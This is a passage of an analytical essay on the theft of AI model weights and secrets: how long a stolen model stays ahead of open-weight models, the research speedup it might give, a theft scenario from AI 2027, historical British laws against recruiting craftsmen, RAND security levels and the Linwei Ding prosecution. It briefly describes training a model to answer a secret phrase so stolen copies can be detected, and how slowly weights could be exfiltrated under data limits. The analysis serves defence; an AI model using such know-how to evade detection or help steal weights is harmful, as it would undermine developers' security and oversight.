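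Suppose the thief would have had an equally capable model in L months without stealing, by training or downloading one, and needs d months to put the stolen weights to use. The theft therefore benefits the thief for L − d months. The stolen model keeps working after that, but the thief is no better off than without the theft.

Delay therefore matters more to a thief of weights than it did to Russia. Three years was short compared with how long Russia's new methods and machines lasted, but a one-month delay would use up a quarter of a four-month advantage.

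### How far behind are the free models?

Open-weight models limit L, because a thief with the chips to run a stolen model can usually download an open-weight one instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. Both figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. If L is four months and d is one, the thief gets three useful months.

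Later estimates vary widely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that GLM-5.2, the previous version, was four to seven months behind, and that older open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese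 models might soon trail by as much as nine months because the United States had tightened its chip controls.

| Estimate | Lag (L) | Useful life if d is 1 month | Useful life if d is 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, at release | 2 months | 1 month | None |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| AISI, hacking | 4–7 months | 3–6 months | 1–4 months |
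| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 5–6 months | 3–4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, possible future lag | 9 months | 8 months | 6 months |

These estimates use different tests, so the table does not show a trend. They also measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models, whereas a thief needs to know how long the stolen model will stay ahead.

The difference can be large. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Capabilities Index when OpenAI released it in August 2025. The first open-weight model in Epoch AI's table to beat that was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026. Closed models had passed K2.6's score only five months before its release, but someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day would have stayed ahead of open-weight models for more than eight months. The scores have margins of error of several points, so an open-weight model from the winter with a slightly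 lower score may have been as good as GPT-5. Even so, the lead gained from any single theft could differ greatly from the four-month average.

### Models that nobody else has yet

A thief who takes a model before its release gains extra time. If the theft happens three months before release and open-weight models catch up four months after release, L is seven months. If the thief needs a month to set the model up, its useful life is six months, compared with three if it were stolen at release.

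Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached their published scores earlier with private models, so the published lags probably understate how far ahead a company's best internal model is. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of unreleased models is the real danger to American interests.

L also depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing them. The best American one on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind the closed models at its release. By Raschka's measure, L would be nearly six months instead of two or three for a thief who could download only American models. If nobody published comparable weights, a criminal group that could not train its own model might keep its advantage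 for years.

Chinese companies can also shorten L by distilling American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation. If it did, blocking distillation would slow them down but also make stealing the weights more worthwhile.

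### Who would pay for them?

Banerjee doubts that stolen weights have much commercial value. A thief could try to sell them to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more, but the buyer could soon download a model nearly as good. Banerjee assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would be interested. If the weights stayed useful for three months, a price of $100 million would work out to more than $30 million a month.

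A state that sold public access to the stolen model would probably lose money and risk being caught. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected. He expects states to avoid publishing stolen weights too, because being caught would damage their diplomatic relations. A state would therefore do best to use the model privately, as in his example of an unreleased model that speeds up research.

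His essay is a short list of motives that he says he wrote hastily, and it has no data on what buyers would pay. But the lag figures support his distinction between public and unreleased models. A state that could wait would gain little from a few months' use of a public model, while an unreleased model could give it more time and possibly speed up its research.

### What faster research is worth

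Suppose a stolen model multiplies the speed of research by m, and the thief uses it for t months. The thief's researchers do mt months' worth of work in that time, which saves them (m − 1)t months. The table compares three months of use, as in the example of a released model, with six months for an unreleased one.

| Research speed (m) | Work saved in 3 months | Work saved in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
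| 1.1 | 0.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 24 months |

The theft would hardly matter if the stolen model made work only 1.1 times as fast, but if it made work five times as fast, as in Banerjee's imaginary example, six months with the model would save two years of work.

The table overstates the thief's gain, however, because it compares the stolen model with having no AI. If a free model already made research 1.5 times as fast, a stolen one with an m of 2 would add only half a month of work per month of use, or 1.5 months of work over three months. The developer also has the model that was stolen, and probably a better one by then, so the thief may save a great deal of work and still not catch up.

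The larger values of m should not be read as descriptions of 2026. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that AI would make the leading American company's research twice as fast by December 2026, up from 1.3 times as fast a year earlier. The paper supports AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop, and was published before the models in question existed.

Test scores give a rough check on the trend. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, then by about 12 points over the next year, to GPT-5.5 Pro. The yearly gain came nowhere near doubling, but developers' spending and the difficulty of the remaining problems also changed, and the comparison leaves out models released since the spring. Knowing how much code a developer's AI writes would not settle the value of m either, because researchers also have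 to choose experiments and wait for results.

### When the thief is short of chips

A shortage of chips can make L longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that rate held, a state with half the computing power used to train a model could train an equal one about eight months later. With a quarter, it would need sixteen months, and with an eighth, two years. This assumes that the state learns of the better methods as they appear and cannot download an equal model first.

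By this reasoning, a state with few chips has the most to gain from stealing weights, but it can also do less with them. Suppose a stolen model did all the researchers' work instantly, while experiments on the chips took as long as before. If experiments had taken half the total time, research would go only twice as fast. If they had taken four-fifths, it would go 1.25 times as fast, and three months with the model would save about three weeks. An m of 5 is possible only if experiments had taken at most a fifth of the time.

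China is the obvious case. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory limits China's computing power, and that cheap electricity cannot make up for it. She also writes that researchers at Chinese companies are less free to try new ideas than those at American ones. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

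A thief might also need longer to get the model running. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to one for Huawei's Ascend chips. A thief who had only Huawei chips and stole software written for Nvidia's would have to do similar work before using the model, and each month of that work would add a month to d.

### The theft in AI 2027

In Dean's forecast, China stays about six months behind the best internal American models until early 2027, then steals the weights of the most advanced one. Dean calls the leading American company OpenBrain and the leading Chinese company DeepCent. The research speeds below are his forecasts, and the last column shows their ratio.

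| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | OpenBrain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 times |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 times |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 times |

In the spring the theft keeps China almost level while both sides speed up. By August OpenBrain is pulling away again, because its newer models do more of the research. Part of the difference at the end of the year comes from American cyberattacks, which Dean expects to cut DeepCent's research speed by 40 per cent. Without them, OpenBrain would still be about three times as fast as DeepCent. Even in a scenario where m is enormous, one theft brings a large but brief benefit.

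Dean's scenario places the theft in 2027, but some of his other predictions can already be checked. He expected China to start merging its AI companies into a national project around mid-2026, but in November DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot still appeared to be working separately. He also expected the leading Chinese company to guard its weights about as well as its American rival by December, but Moonshot had just published the weights of the best Chinese model. The public evidence does not fit this part of the scenario, though a secret government project might also exist.

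His figure of a six-month lag has held up better. It is the lag behind private American models, so it is consistent with a lag of two to four months behind public ones if companies keep their best models private for a few months. Outsiders can't check whether they do.

At a workshop on AI security in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal the weights of a leading American model before 2030. People who choose to attend such a workshop may be more worried about theft than others in the field.

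### Stealing again

A thief could extend the advantage by stealing each new model. If each theft gave three useful months, four thefts a year would keep the thief continuously ahead of the free models. If each stolen model were unreleased and gave six useful months, two thefts a year would be enough.

Copying the weights may take time. Dean rates a company's defences by whether they could stop a given kind of attacker from taking the weights in under two months. If a thief started on the day of a model's release and needed two months to get the file out unnoticed and another month to set it up, a four-month L would leave one useful month.

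Banerjee says a thief might have only one chance, because the developer would improve its security afterwards, though he would not be surprised if there were many chances. Dean expects the American government to discover the theft within a month. But he estimates that going from the security he expects in 2026 to a level that could keep out the most capable states would take about a year, which would leave time for a second attempt. The second theft would probably be worth less than the first if the thief had used the first model to catch up, since L would then be shorter.

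### Harm without a lead

A criminal or terrorist only needs a model that is good enough for the job and that nobody can stop them using, even if everybody else has one as good. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned their accounts. Anthropic could not have cut off someone running a stolen copy in this way.

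The same is true of models that anyone can download, and some of these are already capable enough for certain attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A hacker who wanted to do only this would gain little by stealing a closed model.

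Stealing a closed model adds to the danger when no open-weight model can do the same job. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. In April 2026, AISI found that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. Somebody who stole a model soon after such a jump could attack systems before their owners had time to prepare.

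For that purpose, a useful life of one month could be plenty. A state hoping to overtake a rival in AI research needs the model for long enough to build a better one, but a group planning one large cyberattack may need it for only a few days.

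## Did bans and prosecutions protect the secrets, and what would protect weights?

For more than a century, Britain tried to stop foreigners from hiring its craftsmen and buying its machines. Parliament passed the first law in 1719, ended the ban on craftsmen leaving in 1824, and lifted the last controls on machinery in 1843. AI developers have a similar problem, but they can also lock up the model weights, which are what they most want to protect.

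### What Parliament banned

In 1719 the British Parliament passed *An act to prevent the inconveniencies arising from seducing artificers*, which made it a crime to recruit British craftsmen for work abroad. Harris connects the act with John Law, a Scottish financier in France who had been luring British workers there.

The government later published a summary of the penalties, which Luddite Bicentenary's *12th April 1814* (2014) reprints in full. A recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence, and a year in prison and a fine of whatever amount the court chose for a second. A craftsman already working abroad had six months to come home after a British diplomat warned him. If he stayed, he forfeited his land and goods in Britain, could no longer inherit anything there, and legally became an alien. If a man seemed to be preparing to leave, a magistrate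 could make him give security or wait in jail for his trial, on the oath of a single witness.

An Act of 1750 raised the fine on recruiters to £500 for each craftsman. It also banned the export of tools, but only those used in the wool and silk trades. Customs officers who knowingly let such tools through lost their posts, and anyone who successfully sued an offender received half the fine.

Further Acts between 1774 and 1786 extended the export ban to other trades, and to models and plans as well as machines. The ban seems to have covered the iron trade only from 1785. Charles Gascoigne began sending Carron's gun-making plans to Russia in the second half of 1784, so the first plans may have left Scotland legally.

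| Act | What it banned | Main penalty | Did it cover gun founding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1719 | Recruiting craftsmen for work abroad; staying abroad after a warning | Recruiter: up to £100 and three months in prison. Craftsman: loss of property and legal protection | Yes, as work in iron, brass or other metals |
| 1750 | Recruiting, with heavier penalties; exporting wool and silk tools | £500 per craftsman and a year in prison; £200 and loss of the tools | Founders yes, foundry machines no |
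| 1774–1786 | Exporting machines, models and plans in further trades | £200 and loss of the goods | Machines and plans yes, from 1785 |

None of these Acts banned the export of finished guns, and Carron sold Russia 527 of them. The controls therefore applied mainly to the means of making guns, whereas the gun licences of 1574 governed who received the guns.

### Who got caught?

The arrests after Gascoigne left in 1786 show how the laws worked in the gun trade. The workmen soon went free, the recruiter stayed in custody, and the court could only outlaw the three people who failed to appear. Gascoigne had obtained a pardon before he sailed.

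William Wilkinson's case was more embarrassing for the government. He worked for years at Indret and Le Creusot, partly in wartime, but was back in Birmingham by May 1787, apparently a free man. Under the 1719 Act, he would have lost his property only if he had ignored an official warning to come home.

Such warnings worked at first. Soon after the Act passed, British diplomats persuaded many of the craftsmen in France to return. But some of the original organisers went back to France, and the recruiting started again. Harris's history follows French efforts for another eighty years, in steel, glass, steam engines and textiles, and much of it concerns what France obtained despite the Act.

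The government also admitted, at the start of a notice of April 1814, that craftsmen had gone abroad "from Time to Time" to practise their trades illegally. The Gazette, the official newspaper, had printed the same warning in an earlier issue and printed it again later. Peace with France was returning that month, so officials may have expected more departures.

This evidence probably makes the laws look weaker than they were. Letters and payrolls record the founders who reached Russia, but not those who stayed at home because they feared losing their inheritance. The laws clearly failed to stop the transfer of skills, but it is much harder to know how many people they discouraged.

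### Did the laws cause delay or only expense?

A recruiter convicted of luring away the twelve craftsmen in Gascoigne's first party could have been fined £6,000, at £500 a man. That was more than two years of Gascoigne's Russian salary and enough to ruin most private agents, but the Russian empress could easily have repaid it. Prison was a better deterrent, because a foreign government could not serve the sentence for its agent. However, one of Gascoigne's recruiters was the Russian ambassador, whom a British court could hardly have jailed.

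The laws may have made experts more expensive to hire. Gascoigne's salary in Russia was £1,800 a year higher than his replacement's at Carron, and some of that difference may have paid for the legal risk. But Russia was also paying him to move far from home and take over a failing foundry, so nobody can say how much the law added.

Gascoigne also complained of a shortage of workers and instruments after the arrests, which suggests some delay. But the foundry was making good guns in quantity within about three years of his arrival, so any delay the arrests caused probably lasted months rather than years.

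War seems to have done much more than the law to keep people in Britain. The Acts against emigration were in force before and after the fighting with France ended in 1815, yet British residents took out hardly any French patents until the peace, and then more than a thousand. Some of this increase came after Parliament repealed the ban on emigration, and filing a patent was not the same as smuggling out a workman, but the increase is large enough to suggest that the war mattered more.

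The laws also harmed innocent craftsmen. A magistrate could act on one witness's oath, which was convenient for any employer who wanted to keep his staff. In the 1620s, John Browne had stopped a Scottish competitor from hiring his men by claiming that the real plan was to take them abroad. The Act of 1719 gave later employers a legal procedure for making the same accusation.

### Why a file is easier to guard

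A cannon founder carried his skill with him, so his employer could not lock it away, and the government could protect it only by watching or threatening him. A developer, however, can keep a model's weights on a few guarded systems, limit who has access to them, and let everyone else use the model without being able to copy its weights.

Weights are also large, so a limit on outgoing data could slow a theft. If a developer let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the systems that hold the weights, copying out a model of 1,050 gigabytes, the size of the trillion-parameter example above, would take 105 days. That is nearly all of a four-month lead over open-weight models. A smaller or compressed model would take less time, and the limit would help only if a thief could not get around it. Customers of an AI service mostly receive text, which takes up very little space, so the limit need not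 get in their way.

A developer needs to stop the theft of weights before it is complete, because nobody can recall a copied file. While Gascoigne's men were rebuilding the Russian foundry, Britain could still try to recall them or prevent others from joining them, but someone who had copied a complete set of weights might be using them within weeks. The threat of punishment could still discourage an employee, though it would do less to discourage a foreign agency whose staff never entered the country.

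### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights set out five security levels, each describing the defences a developer would need against a particular class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues supplements these with five matching levels for algorithmic insights.

| Level | Attackers it should keep out | Main protections for insights |
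|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Normal good practice in the industry, with some limits on who knows what |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and disloyal insiders | Formal classification of secrets, programmes to detect insider threats, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | Isolated workplaces, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
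| 5 | The same agencies when the target is a top priority | Stricter versions of these measures |

The central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and computer system only the information needed for the job. An insight may exist at once in code, a design document and several researchers' heads, so securing one copy does little good. An insight's value also does not indicate how easy it is to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend keeping insights in fewer places and letting fewer people know the whole of any one insight.

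Gun foundries had something like compartments by accident, because their workmen specialised. This helped only against a recruiter who took one man, and Gascoigne took people from most stages of the process. Compartments in an AI company would have the same weakness against a rival rich enough to hire several people. They would also do little to protect an idea that can be explained in two sentences, because anyone given access to it would learn the whole idea.

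RAND's experts thought that even the least capable attackers could often get insights through people, such as when an employee talks too freely at a conference or a party. At most twenty experts answered yes or no to whether each kind of attack was feasible, so their answers don't measure how often secrets leak, but they do fit what happened in the gun trade.

### What the strictest levels cost

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 1 and 2 should slow a developer's work only a little, and a developer could probably reach level 3 without changing the company beyond recognition. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the company operates. Researchers would work in closed facilities and could not talk freely to colleagues in other compartments, and some measures might need the government's help. According to the RAND report, security is likely to conflict with productivity more sharply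 for insights than for weights, because insights come up in everybody's daily work.

It often takes many people to try out and refine an improved training method. If a company hides the method from most of its engineers, they may waste time on a problem that a colleague has already solved.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the lost productivity, but it could erase a developer's lead over its rivals. A developer four months ahead would lose 1.2 months of its lead in a year if security slowed its research by 10 per cent and its rivals continued as before. If security slowed its research by a third, it would lose the whole lead in a year, even if it kept its secrets.

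This loss would be worth accepting if thieves would otherwise have taken more, but nobody knows how much they would have taken. RAND suggests that a company might reasonably adopt level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. It does not tell developers which level to choose or which insights to keep secret.

### The case of Linwei Ding

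The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved designs. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founding another, Zhisuan.

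The documents Ding took described the chips in Google's AI supercomputers, the software that makes thousands of those chips work together, and a network card that carries data between machines. The Justice Department's list does not include a trained model. The theft was like taking the plans of a gun foundry and its boring mills without taking a gun. Much of the material also fell outside what RAND means by algorithmic insight, because it concerned the computers rather than the methods of training a model on them.

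Ding's company, Zhisuan, would have needed chips, money and skilled engineers as well as plans, but Ding seems to have thought that plans would be enough. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions the company's experience with Google's platform and continues, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, which is much less than a copy of Google's supercomputer.

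A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, months after copying the files.

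On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that did not reflect how serious the theft was. The 1750 Act had set almost the same prison term for recruiting a single craftsman.

Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is also appealing to restore the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies ever having invested in Zhisuan.

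Ding was sentenced more than four years after he first copied files. A punishment that slow may deter other employees, but it can't protect a secret valuable for only a few months.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

The public record up to December 2026 seems to contain no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, though the latest reporting on this dates from October. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, Alper says that few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights are known, and describes none. The report is about Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, who had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt to get at their weights and for details of their defences.

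This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Browne knew at once when his founders disappeared, and could have them stopped on the road. A developer might not notice that someone had copied its weights, and if it did, it might prefer not to tell its customers.

Companies have been more willing to complain about distillation. OpenAI says a large group of users tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning in July 2026, and it believes the core of the group had links to Moonshot AI. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI counted up to 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI also confirmed that Moonshot had not broken into its systems.

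OpenAI and Moonshot are competitors, and the dates only partly fit the accusation. The campaign allegedly began on 1 July, but Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the requests from the busiest days can't have helped train that version. Still, guarding the weights file would not prevent this kind of copying. A developer has to monitor how customers use the model, which is a different job from monitoring servers or staff.

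### Guarding people and guarding files

A developer that can build only one strong set of defences should probably use it to protect the weights. The file is in a known place, few people need direct access to it, and a thief who gets it has a working model at once. The main drawback is that researchers who need to examine or retrain the model directly would have to wait for permission or use restricted tools. Each additional data centre that runs the model is another place to defend, so a cautious developer may also have to serve fewer customers or serve them more slowly.

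Strong protection for weights still depends partly on the people who run the guarded systems. But a company can vet and supervise a few dozen administrators much more thoroughly than it can control what a thousand researchers say to their friends.

Protecting insights depends mostly on the people who hold them, and good pay and fair treatment are probably better than strict vetting and travel limits. Browne got his founders back by promising them enough work that they had no reason to leave, and Gascoigne was much easier to recruit because he was bankrupt and at odds with his partners. Good pay and fair treatment would not have stopped every founder from leaving, and they might not have stopped Ding, but strict vetting and travel limits treat the whole staff as suspects. They could drive away researchers a company needs, particularly those with family abroad, and some of them might take what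 they know to a competitor.

Stricter control of insights is most justified when the likely thief is a state that already has the chips and engineers to use a stolen training method. The same restrictions would protect very little against a criminal group without those resources, and would slow the developer's research.
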